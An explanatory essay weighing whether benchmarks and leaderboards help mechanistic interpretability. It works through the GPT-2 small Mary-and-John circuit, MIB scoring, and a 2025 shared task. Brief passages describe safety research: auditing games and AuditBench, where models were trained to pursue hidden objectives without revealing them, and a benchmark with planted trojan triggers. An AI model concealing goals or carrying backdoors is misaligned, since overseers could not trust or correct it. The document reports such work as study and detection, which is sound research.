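# Whether standardized leaderboards help or harm mechanistic interpretability research

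## What would a leaderboard for interpretability measure?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal components produce its behaviour. Developers design the training procedure, but the procedure sets the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does. Researchers can inspect every parameter and still not know how the network arrives at an answer. Testing only a network's answers doesn't show this either. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that two networks can give identical answers but compute them in different ways, one of them by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Much of the work is motivated by safety, because a model's internal workings might reveal a dangerous aim that isn't apparent from its answers.

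Mechanistic interpretability methods have multiplied, and some researchers want to rank them on shared tests, as other branches of machine learning rank models. What such a ranking would measure depends on what the methods produce, most of which can be illustrated with a single unfinished sentence.

### One sentence inside a small model

A language model, which predicts the next piece of text, should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it, with a drink in place of the apple, to explain part of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with about 117 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. The task has since become one of the most studied in the field, partly because the right answer is a single token,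 the unit of text that a model reads and writes.

Even here, researchers define success in more than one way. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the model ranked "Mary" above "John", and GPT-2 small did so 99.3% of the time. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), used the model's top choice from its whole vocabulary, which was right 92% of the time on the benchmark's own sentences. The figure in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) is 79.7%.

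GPT-2 small turns each token of the sentence into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through 12 layers. In every layer, components called attention heads move information between positions in the sentence, and other components, called MLPs, transform the information at each position. Each component adds its output to the running list:

list after a layer = list before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

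The numbers at any point in the model are its activations. Because the model adds its components' outputs together, a researcher can isolate what one component contributed. At the end, the model converts the list of numbers at the last position into a score for every possible next token. Wang and colleagues subtracted John's score from Mary's and used the difference as their metric. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences.

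A single neuron, meaning one number in the list of activations, usually does not stand for one concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that may respond both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that represent a concept, such as "this name has occurred before". They have not agreed on what qualifies as a feature. Bereska and Gavves, who call the notion "central yet elusive", require that a feature not break down into simpler independent factors. Barez and colleagues require that changing the feature should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. Anyone who wants to rank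 methods for finding features must first choose between definitions like these.

A featurizer is a function that maps activations into a new space where researchers look for features. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers train it to reproduce the original activations while keeping most features at zero, without telling it which concepts to find, and then try to work out what each feature stands for. The reconstructions are imperfect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

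To use a probe, the researcher chooses a concept in advance and trains a small classifier to detect it in the activations. For example, one could train a probe on the activations at the last word of the apple sentence to tell which of the two names occurred twice. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes can work on activations with no causal connection to the output. In steering, the researcher instead adds a vector to the activations, or subtracts one, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. If some direction marked the repeated name, then shifting the activations to mark Mary as repeated should make the model more likely to output "John".

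### From interventions to a circuit

Steering is one example of an intervention, which means changing internal activations to see how the output changes. Activation patching is a more precise intervention that needs a second input. The researcher runs the model on a sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, saves the activations of one attention head, and pastes them into the run on the apple sentence. If Mary's lead over John drops sharply, that head was carrying information the task needs. Wang and colleagues refined the technique to alter only the connection from one component to another, and then worked backwards from the output.

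They ended with a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they held responsible for the behaviour. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and works in three main steps. First, one group of heads detects at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. Another group then carries this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from both mentions of John. Finally, the "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy "Mary" to the output.

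To check the account, Wang and colleagues disabled every attention head outside the circuit by replacing its activations with averages over sentences with unrelated names. The remaining model came within 0.46 of the full model's lead of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. This test measures faithfulness, which is how well a proposed explanation reproduces the model's behaviour under intervention.

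A faithful circuit can still leave out relevant heads. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, they expected the model to fail, but Mary's lead fell by only 5% because other heads, inactive until then, took over. A smaller circuit without these backup heads scored about as well on faithfulness as the 26-head one. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly when the same heads are removed from both. Their circuit passed when they removed heads at random but failed when they searched for the most damaging combinations. These produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the original lead.

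### Why there is usually no answer key

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, data and scoring rules that researchers use to compare methods, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of the methods by their scores. Image classification is a simple example. People label a large set of photographs, and anyone who doubts a label can check it by looking at the photograph. A classifier labels the same photographs, and its score is the share of its labels that match the human ones.

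The apple sentence also has a label of this sort, "Mary", but we can use it to grade the model's answer and not an explanation of how the model reached it. To grade explanations, a benchmark would need ground truth, which here means independent knowledge of the mechanism that the method is supposed to find. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) states that nobody has this knowledge for the models that researchers care about.

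An obvious substitute is to use a carefully researched circuit as the answer key and score other methods against it. The backup heads show one weakness of this approach, since even the best hand-made account of GPT-2 small has known gaps. A second weakness is that some of the methods under test are now AI agents trained on the literature, which could score well by recalling a published circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a GPT-5 answer that describes the name movers and their helpers, with head numbers. The answer also credits the discovery to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

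Benchmark designers have to decide what counts as a good explanation. Mueller and colleagues, who run two public leaderboards, call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field".

### Three kinds of test

**Recovering a built-in mechanism.** Researchers don't have a known mechanism to check explanations against in ordinary models, but they can build models that have one. Tracr compiles a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, so researchers know the mechanism exactly. However, compiled networks are very different from trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and they contain no superposition.

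Gupta and colleagues took a middle course by training 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. During training they swapped activations in the network, made the same swap in the known program, and penalised the network whenever the two outputs disagreed. They also penalised it if a swap outside the intended circuit changed the answer, which makes the network less likely to compute the answer elsewhere. One of the 86 has six layers of four heads each and follows a simplified version of the Mary and John circuit.

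On models like these, one can count how many of the true connections a method found and how many false ones it added. Gupta and colleagues could distinguish two circuit-finding methods that an earlier comparison had left hard to tell apart. They also checked realism on 11 tasks, and found that removing components from their models had effects closer to those in normally trained networks than removing components from Tracr's models did. But those networks had learned the same toy tasks. It is harder to tell whether methods that recover a tidy, designed mechanism would also work on a large model whose mechanisms nobody designed.

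**Scoring by intervention on an ordinary model.** The researcher takes an existing model, changes something inside it, and measures how well the proposed explanation predicts the result. The 87% for the Mary and John circuit is a score of this kind. Most of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark also scores this way, using formulas that combine faithfulness across circuits of many sizes. Features can be tested similarly. If a featurizer has isolated the feature that marks the repeated name, replacing its value with the one from another sentence should change the output predictably.

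The test requires no answer key and runs on models that people actually use, but the score depends on how one tampers. Mueller and colleagues point out that replacing a name in the sentence with a random one changes the task. The test then measures how the model chooses Mary over a random name, which may involve different mechanisms from choosing her over John.

**Succeeding at a downstream task.** A downstream task is one whose success is defined without reference to interpretability. Wang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. Their circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so they expected that repeating Mary as well would cause errors. When they inserted a remark such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. A control sentence that repeated John instead did no harm. Wang and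 colleagues concede that someone could have found the trick without the circuit, given enough effort. Tests of this kind therefore need a baseline, a simple existing method that the new one should beat.

The safety versions are more ambitious. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an auditing game, in which investigators try to find a property that others have planted in a model. One team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective without revealing it, and other teams then examined the model to find the objective. Several succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to those samples failed. *AuditBench* (2026) turns the idea into a benchmark with 56 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known property. An AI agent investigates each one with a given set of tools, and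 the benchmark scores the tools by the agent's success.

An auditing game has an answer key, but it records only which behaviour the trainers planted, not how the network carries it out. A tool can therefore win without examining the network's activations. The planted behaviour is also a proxy, used in today's models because researchers cannot yet test directly for the dangers they expect from future systems.

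Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) made an earlier version of this distinction in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They separated functionally grounded evaluation, which scores explanations by a formal proxy without human subjects, from application-grounded evaluation, which measures whether explanations help people do a real task.

### What the disagreement is about

The dispute over leaderboards involves three separate questions, and answering yes to one does not require answering yes to the others.

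For a leaderboard's scores to be valid, a higher score should mean that a method more accurately captures what the model does or, on a downstream task, that the method itself caused the improvement. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a reason to check this before trusting a ranking.

Whether rankings improve research depends more on how researchers respond to them than on how networks work. Even with a perfectly valid score, researchers might spend their time on tiny gains or drop work that wouldn't raise their score on any benchmark. Rankings could also help despite an imperfect score, for example by showing that a popular method loses to a simple baseline.

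The tasks on a leaderboard may not matter for safety. A method could recover the Mary and John mechanism exactly, and a leaderboard could make a hundred research groups better at doing so, without helping anyone tell whether a model is concealing a goal. Sharkey and colleagues use "streetlight interpretability" to describe studying tasks because they are simple to define and take apart, and they note that attempts on arbitrary tasks have been less successful.

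## Why do researchers want shared benchmarks?

Researchers want shared benchmarks partly because interpretability methods are hard to compare across papers. The team that invents a method usually also chooses the tasks, metric and rival methods used to evaluate it. When two teams choose differently, readers can't tell which method is better.

### Results that nobody can compare

Barez and colleagues use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), circuits and steering vectors to illustrate the problem. Researchers judge SAEs by how accurately and sparsely they reconstruct activations, circuits by faithfulness, and steering vectors by how far they shift the model's behaviour. All three can be used to steer a model, but nobody could tell from these measures which one steers best.

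Two papers that report the same quantity may have measured different things. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two purposes. Some want to find the components that help a model do the task, while others want every component with a measurable effect, including those that hurt. Suppose an attention head in GPT-2 small pushes the model towards the wrong answer, "John", in the apple sentence. Only researchers with the second purpose should include that head in the circuit. Some studies search for components with one purpose and score the result according to the other.

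When researchers choose their own tests, weak results are also harder to catch. According to Barez and colleagues, papers often report selected examples, omit failures and skip comparisons with simple alternatives such as random activations or single neurons. For Sharkey and colleagues, the highest standard is a fair comparison with relevant baselines on real tasks that were not cherry-picked. Such comparisons are still uncommon, and interpretability tools have not been consistently useful in those attempted so far. Without these comparisons, Sharkey and colleagues expect a bias towards methods that work only in the best case and on simple tasks.

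Advocates of benchmarks want every method to take the same test, so that authors can no longer choose flattering examples or leave out a strong competing method. A bad idea would fail after one submission, before other teams had built on it, and a newcomer could look up the best method and try to improve it. The effort a test takes matters because, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, researchers have often validated their hypotheses poorly for lack of time and mental effort.

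Sharkey and colleagues recommend benchmarks in fairly modest terms, calling benchmarking "a proven approach to making incremental improvements" in other areas of machine learning. Their argument therefore depends on how closely interpretability resembles those areas.

### The common task method

Speech recognition is the oldest of the usual examples. In the 1970s, research teams funded by the US defence research agency, now called DARPA, worked on the same task but measured their systems on different recordings. A NATO group compiled a common database in the early 1980s, but researchers had no strong incentive to use it. That changed in the mid-1980s, when DARPA began to hold organised evaluations with the government's standards laboratory. Pallett, who worked for the laboratory and not for a competitor, set out the rules for one early round in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark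 Tests* (1987). The round was to use both selected recordings from a speech database and live speakers.

The organisers kept changing the tests. *CSR Corpus Development* describes how DARPA replaced a set of recordings it had used for five years with a harder one, meant for unlimited vocabulary and spontaneous speech. By 1994, one part of the evaluation required every team to use the same training data and the same model of likely word sequences, so differences in score reflected how well each system interpreted the sounds.

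This approach is called the common task method, or common task framework. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) lists its parts as agreed training data and metrics, a secret test set, a public leaderboard, and impartial third parties who create the data and do the scoring. The secret test set makes it hard to tune a system to the answers, and the third parties stop researchers from scoring their own work. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) calls self-reporting "a flawed premise". It finds weak baselines, reporting bias and inconsistent evaluation in machine learning for science and engineering, so these problems are not unique to interpretability.

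Image classification followed the same pattern with ImageNet, a contest on a large set of labelled photographs. Deep learning became prominent when a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, gives more credit to the contest than to the winner. He argues that similar contests had already brought machines from poor to human-level performance on faces, fingerprints and voices, using older techniques. He also believes that a different technique could have taken deep learning's place in 2012 and attracted the same investment, though this is a conjecture that cannot be tested.

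Donoho attributes the speed of machine learning's progress to the combination of three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and competing on challenges. He thinks fields with only two of them advance notably more slowly. Interpretability researchers could adopt the first two without ranking anyone, but his argument gives no way to tell how much of the benefit they would get.

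Speech and image tasks also had reliable answers that were easy to obtain. A person can write down what a speaker said, and a program can count the words a system got wrong. That count is close to what users care about, so a team that lowered it on new recordings had almost certainly built a better speech recogniser.

### Casper's criticism of safety research

Stephen Casper brought the demand for benchmarks to the AI safety community in a twelve-part series of posts, which began in February 2023 with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. He took an engineer's view, that an interpretation is good to the extent that someone can do something useful with it. To assess the wider field, he looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference. There were four, and he thought none convincingly connected its method to anything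 of practical value. In one, the researchers judged by eye that their images were clearer than a competitor's. Four papers are a very small sample, but selecting them by title prevented Casper from picking easy targets.

He was just as critical of the safety community's own work. Its researchers, he argued, studied toy tasks, showed off their best examples, relied on huge amounts of expert labour and had produced no tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. He criticised, for example, Wang and colleagues' account of the Mary and John circuit, in which the model discards any name that occurs twice and gives the one that remains. In Casper's counterexample, Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and the model must name the person Bob gives roller skates to. Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so the rule would give "Alice", but GPT-2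 small correctly answers "Charlie".

The circuit therefore explains only how the model handles a restricted set of sentences, and the model must handle others differently. An independent test-writer might have caught this, but a benchmark can also have the same restriction. Mueller and colleagues included the task in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and although they put new names and objects in the hidden test set, the sentences still have the Mary and John form.

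Casper wanted benchmarks that measure how well a tool helps people, or automated systems, to predict a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, to edit the network, or to replace it with something simpler. He and his colleagues built a benchmark for the first of these tasks. They planted 12 trojans, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave, and tested nine methods that generate inputs to reveal what a network responds to. People tried to identify each trigger from these inputs in a multiple-choice test. Several methods did poorly, including three of the four versions of feature visualisation, a well-known technique. Even with the better methods, people found the right trigger less than half the time on average, and the best results came from using all nine methods together.

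This is a good example of what advocates hope for, since one experiment exposed weaknesses that the usual attractive pictures would have hidden. But a demanding practical test may leave most of the field unranked. Casper knew of only nine methods that could attempt this one, because most interpretability tools analyse how a network handles examples the researcher already has.

### What the makers of a leaderboard wanted

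Mueller and colleagues instead rank methods by how well they locate the mechanism behind a behaviour, whether or not anyone can use the result. They were frustrated that researchers compared new methods with old ones through improvised evaluations, which made it hard to know whether the field was advancing. Earlier benchmarks compared methods of a single class, or covered specific tasks and models. They intend their leaderboards to encourage progress and show which tools currently work best.

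The benchmark's design follows the common task method closely. Researchers can experiment on a public test set, but for the official ranking they upload their circuits or featurizers to be scored on a private one. Mueller and colleagues also worried that studying the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", meaning small gains that don't carry over to other tasks, so they combined two familiar tasks with two kinds of multiple-choice question that interpretability researchers had rarely or never studied.

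A competition later in 2025 tested whether other researchers would take part. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that four teams entered ten methods, which they acknowledge was a small turnout. The entrants built on the best existing work, as advocates had predicted. One team combined the scores of several established circuit-finding methods and matched or beat the strongest baselines on most of the tests it entered. Another added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search, the leading method for finding features. The average success rate on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 58% to 70% on a test of whether a method had isolated the feature for a city's country.

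The organisers could not tell whether the second team had found more of what the model uses. A flexible enough non-linear featurizer can find almost any feature, even one that is not in the model, because the featurizer may learn the concept itself. Arad and colleagues asked for further checks before anyone treated the gain as genuine.

### Furman's objection

A speech recognition system can be judged by whether it transcribes new recordings correctly, regardless of whether the system or some "underlying" process deserves the credit. Interpretability has no comparable score that certifies that someone has understood a network. The researcher Zach Furman based an objection on this difference in 2025. He argued that mainstream machine learning can tolerate weak statistics and hasty experiments because its benchmarks are tied to ground truth and will eventually eliminate ideas that don't work.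 Interpretability researchers who adopt the fast habits of benchmark-driven fields therefore lack the safeguard that made those habits safe.

Furman thought this had already happened several times. His examples were saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a model, work on individual neurons, and work on SAEs. Each attracted great enthusiasm, then stalled when follow-up studies found that much of the apparent insight was noise, was easy to fake, or held only in chosen cases. He conceded this was a little harsh and that SAEs might still prove useful.

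His most vivid evidence came from outside the field. Researchers had applied standard neuroscience techniques, such as disabling components and observing the effect, to the 6502, an old microprocessor whose workings are completely known. The analyses produced plausible explanations that missed how the chip processes information. Interpretability researchers also disable components and build explanations from the results, though they study neural networks rather than chips.

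The chip example can also be used to argue for testing methods on systems whose workings are known, because the chip's known design exposed the failure. One of InterpBench's creators made a similar argument in reply to Furman, proposing that researchers test their methods on realistic models with known mechanisms. Furman agreed that this work was valuable but doubted that people could trust such tests as much as ordinary benchmarks, since a network forced to contain a known mechanism may be unlike the networks people care about.

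I think Furman's argument weakens about half of the advocates' case. It undermines the inference from a high score to real understanding, as the uncertainty over the non-linear featurizers clearly shows. It does much less to undermine comparisons in which a method does badly. If a tool is supposed to help people find hidden triggers and it fails on most of them, we can count that against it without settling whether a high score would show understanding.

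### Stricter tests without a ranking

Furman agrees with the advocates that present standards are too loose, but he would tighten them without a leaderboard. He thinks researchers should ask, before publishing, where they might be fooling themselves and which concrete test would reveal it. He also thinks they should borrow their standards from established sciences such as physics or neuroscience.

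*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability as standards and grades four families of methods against them. No family meets all three. Probes meet the reproducibility standard but SAEs don't, and explanations read from a model's attention patterns meet none. Barez and colleagues propose a longer protocol, in which researchers would repeat an analysis with different random seeds, compare a circuit with random sets of components of the same size, and check whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. They argue that no single dimension of quality is enough, which fits poorly with a leaderboard that ranks entries by one score.

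A team could follow either list without being ranked, but it could also skip the checks its method would fail. The NATO speech database shows what can happen to a common standard when researchers have little reason to use it. A leaderboard run by a third party gives them more reason to use one, because everyone can see a missing or poor result.

The same pressure pushes researchers towards whatever raises their score. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* recommends the common task method, but warns that some communities that adopted it came to focus solely on optimisation. That focus still tended to produce better transcripts in speech recognition, but it will produce better explanations in interpretability only if they earn higher scores.

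## How does the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark rank methods, and what has it found?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) has two tracks, each with its own leaderboard. In the circuit localization track, researchers compete to find the components and connections a model uses for a task. In the causal variable localization track, they compete to isolate one intermediate quantity inside the model, such as the carried digit in an addition problem. Mueller and colleagues chose these tracks because they think most interpretability methods do one or both of these jobs.

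### Tasks, models and hidden questions

Both tracks share four tasks. The first three are the Mary and John task, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, and multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. In the colour questions, the prompt gives the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), so the model only has to pick the right letter. The fourth task, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), consists of grade-school science questions and has an easy and a challenge version. The second track adds RAVEL, a set of prompts about the country, continent and language of cities.

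The four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Mueller and colleagues included a model on a task only if it answered at least 75% of the questions correctly, since a model that can't do a task has no mechanism for it worth finding. This left 12 model-task pairs in the circuit track, counting addition and subtraction separately. Llama-3.1 qualified for every task, and GPT-2 small qualified only for the Mary and John task.

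Every example comes with a counterfactual input, a similar prompt with a different right answer. For the apple sentence, the counterfactual could repeat Mary instead of John: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". The right answer is then "John". Because the pairs are fixed in advance, the benchmark tests every method with the same interventions.

MIB has a training set for finding circuits, a validation set for adjusting methods, a public test set, and a private test set for the official ranking. The private test set has 1,000 Mary and John sentences but only 50 colour questions, so small differences in scores on the colour questions may be due to chance.

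### How a circuit gets its score

To test a circuit, the evaluation code runs the model on the original prompt, but it gives every component outside the circuit the activation it had on the counterfactual prompt. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still answer "Mary". The code then takes the score of the original answer minus the score of the counterfactual answer, here Mary's lead over John. Call this lead m. The faithfulness of a circuit C in a full model N is

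f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m(∅) is the lead when the circuit is empty and every component has its counterfactual activation.

Suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 4 in the full model and trails by 4 with the empty circuit, so m(N) = 4 and m(∅) = −4. A circuit that gives "Mary" a lead of 2 has f = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, so it restores three quarters of the difference. A circuit that gives "Mary" a lead of 8 has f = (8 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 1.5, because that lead is larger than the full model's. This can happen when a circuit leaves out attention heads that reduce the lead of "Mary" over "John".

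Any method can reach f = 1 by including nearly the whole model in its circuit, so MIB requires circuits of nine sizes. These contain at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the model's connections, or edges. A whole component counts as all its outgoing edges, and half of its neurons count as half of those edges. Researchers can also upload an importance score for each edge and have the code select the highest-scoring ones at each size.

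Plotting f against circuit size gives a curve, and MIB computes two scores from it. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and zero is best. If C_k is the circuit with a proportion k of the edges, then

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

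*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) explains how the code estimates the area. The code adds the full model to the nine points as a tenth, where f is 1 by definition, and joins them with straight lines. This gives the 20% circuit about a fifth of the weight, which shows how the two scores can disagree.

Two hypothetical methods produce perfect circuits (f = 1) at every size except 20%. The first method's 20% circuit has f = 0.75, which gives the method a CPR of about 0.95 and a CMD of 0.05. The second method's has f = 1.5, which gives it a CPR of about 1.10 and a CMD of 0.10. Because its 20% circuit overshoots f = 1, the second method scores better on CPR but worse on CMD.

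Arad and colleagues explain that CPR suits researchers who want only the components that help with a task, while CMD suits those who want to explain everything the model does. A safety researcher would usually need CMD, because it also covers unwanted behaviour.

The rule also gives large circuits most of the weight. The 20% and 50% circuits together account for 60% of it, while the five smallest, up to 2%, account for about 3%. Arora and colleagues consider this a flaw, noting that a random ordering of components gets a CPR of about 0.25 simply because f rises to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

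*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3 on a subject-verb agreement task. Circuits built from one ranking of attention heads recovered the behaviour even at the smallest sizes. Circuits built from another ranking recovered nothing until they included about 1% of the heads, and then overshot. The second ranking had the better CPR, 1.01 against 0.94, and very slightly the better CMD, although someone looking for a compact explanation would want the first.

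### What the first circuit results showed

The most exact way to find a circuit is to patch each edge in turn and record the effect, but this requires running the model again for every edge. Most of the methods Mueller and colleagues tested approximate the effect instead. Edge attribution patching estimates the importance of all edges at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradients over several steps between the counterfactual and the original, because the gradient at a single point can be a poor estimate of the effect.

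Methods that use integrated gradients beat plain attribution patching and most other methods. On the Mary and John task, their CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04, compared with about 0.7 for a random ordering. Patching with counterfactual activations worked better than patching with averages. On GPT-2 small, for instance, plain attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactuals and 0.29 with averages. One method that trains a mask to learn which edges to keep also did well.

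Mueller and colleagues also found that circuits made of individual edges beat circuits made of whole components. This holds for CMD, but not for CPR on the colour questions, where the best whole-component method scored 1.87 on Llama-3.1 and the best edge method scored 1.05.

A method's figures in the CPR and CMD columns describe different circuits. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that MIB's code ranks edges by their signed importance for CPR, so harmful edges come last, but by absolute size for CMD, so strongly harmful edges come early. This is how one method can have a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on Gemma-2's Mary and John sentences, though a single curve with an area of 3.20 can't stay within 0.04 of 1. A method that leads both columns has therefore found two good circuits, one for each metric.

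Faithfulness scores have no natural upper limit and don't compare a method's circuit with a known correct one, so Mueller and colleagues added a fifth model to this track. It comes from InterpBench, the collection of networks trained to follow a known circuit. The score for this model is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge in the circuit above a randomly chosen edge outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5.

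The methods ranked differently on the model whose circuit is known. One version of integrated gradients came first with 0.81. Attribution patching with averages, which did poorly on GPT-2 small, came close behind with 0.78, while another version of integrated gradients, among the best on the Mary and John task, scored only 0.71. This is one small artificial model, so the result may not generalise. But it is the only part of the leaderboard where faithfulness can be compared with the true circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines the same concern about faithfulness by testing whether the worse of two equally large circuits can score higher.

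### Swapping one variable at a time

The second track starts from a simple algorithm that the model might be using. For two-digit addition, the algorithm adds the ones, carries a one if necessary, and adds the tens. The carried one is a causal variable, and the researcher has to find where in the model's activations it is stored.

The test is called an interchange intervention. For example, the original problem might be 13 + 25, which has no carry, and the counterfactual 17 + 26, which has one. If we run the algorithm on 13 + 25 but set the carry to its value in the counterfactual, the tens digit goes up from 3 to 4, and the result is 48 instead of 38.

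The researcher then does the same to the language model. The featurizer converts an activation from each run into features, and the researcher takes the features thought to hold the carry in the 17 + 26 run and copies only those into the 13 + 25 run. The featurizer must be invertible so that the altered features can be turned back into an activation. If the model now answers 48, the intervention has succeeded. Faithfulness in this track is the percentage of pairs on which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

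RAVEL works the same way. If a featurizer has isolated the feature for a city's continent, copying that feature from a run on Tokyo into a run on Paris should make the model place Paris in Asia, without changing its answer when the prompt asks for the country.

Distributed alignment search did best overall. It uses labelled pairs of prompts to learn a rotation of the activation space in which swapping a few dimensions has the predicted effect. On Llama-3.1 it reached 94% for the letter of the right answer in the colour questions, averaged over the model's layers, and 77% for the answer's position in the list, but only 54% for the carry in addition problems. A low score like this could mean that the featurizer missed the variable or that the model doesn't add by carrying.

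Mueller and colleagues also tested SAEs. They first trained a mask to select which standard dimensions of the activation (the raw numbers, with no featurizer) to swap. Then they trained the same kind of mask over SAE features. The comparison is fair in that both masks learned from the same labelled pairs and differed only in the units they could select.

SAE features did no better than the standard dimensions. For the position of the right answer on Gemma-2, SAE features averaged 51% across layers and the standard dimensions 63%. For a city's language on Llama-3.1, the figures were 55% and 58%. Mueller and colleagues name one exception, the continent variable on Gemma-2, but there SAE features led by only one point at the best layer (72% to 71%) and trailed by two points on average across layers.

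The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark paper describes its SAE results as highly variable, sometimes near the best methods and sometimes near the worst. The test covered only variables that the benchmark's designers had named beforehand. The results are therefore evidence against SAEs as a way to locate a known concept, but they don't show how well SAEs find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

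Some of the tests are also easier than they look. When the variable was the letter of the right answer, swapping the entire activation without a featurizer succeeded 100% of the time at the best layer of both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. No featurizer could do better, so only the averages over layers can distinguish the methods on this variable.

### The 2025 competition

BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting language models, ran the 2025 competition on MIB. The rules in BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025) let researchers submit up to twice a week from 14 May to 1 August and leave out some models and tasks. Three of the four teams entered the circuit track, submitting eight methods in total.

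Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*. Their parallel ensemble averaged the edge scores from three versions of attribution patching. Their sequential ensemble used the scores from one of these versions as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. Their best entry, a hybrid, averaged all four sets of scores. Mondorf and colleagues weighted every method equally and acknowledge that a smarter weighting might do better.

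Nikankin and colleagues kept the usual edge scores and changed how to choose edges from them. In GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the edges switched between helpful and harmful when the scores were recalculated on different samples of the Mary and John data. They therefore used bootstrapping, which meant drawing ten random resamples of the training data, and dropped the edges whose sign (helpful or harmful) was uncertain. For CMD, they also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for helpful edges. They replaced the usual step-by-step selection with an optimisation program that finds the connected circuit with the highest total score.

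The optimisation program was much better at maximising the total, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. On the public test set, the team's chosen combinations beat the usual selection in four of six cases on both CMD and CPR, mostly by small margins. On GPT-2 small, CMD fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the edge scores limit the results, since even perfect selection can't make up for wrong scores. They also had to choose the share of helpful edges separately for each model and task, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from tuning.

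The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. An edge can belong to many paths, so removing it disturbs all of them. Their method removes the effect of one path without disturbing the others.

The organisers' tables put these entries beside methods from the original benchmark. A dash marks a combination that the team did not submit.

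| Task and model | Score | Strongest baseline | Hybrid ensemble | Edge selection | Path scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | CPR | 2.30 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| | CMD | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | CPR | 1.63 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 0.35 |
| | CMD | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.1 | CPR | 2.08 | – | 2.39 | – |
| | CMD | 0.01 | – | 0.01 | – |
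| Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | CPR | 1.87 | – | 1.22 | – |
| | CMD | 0.09 | – | 0.45 | – |

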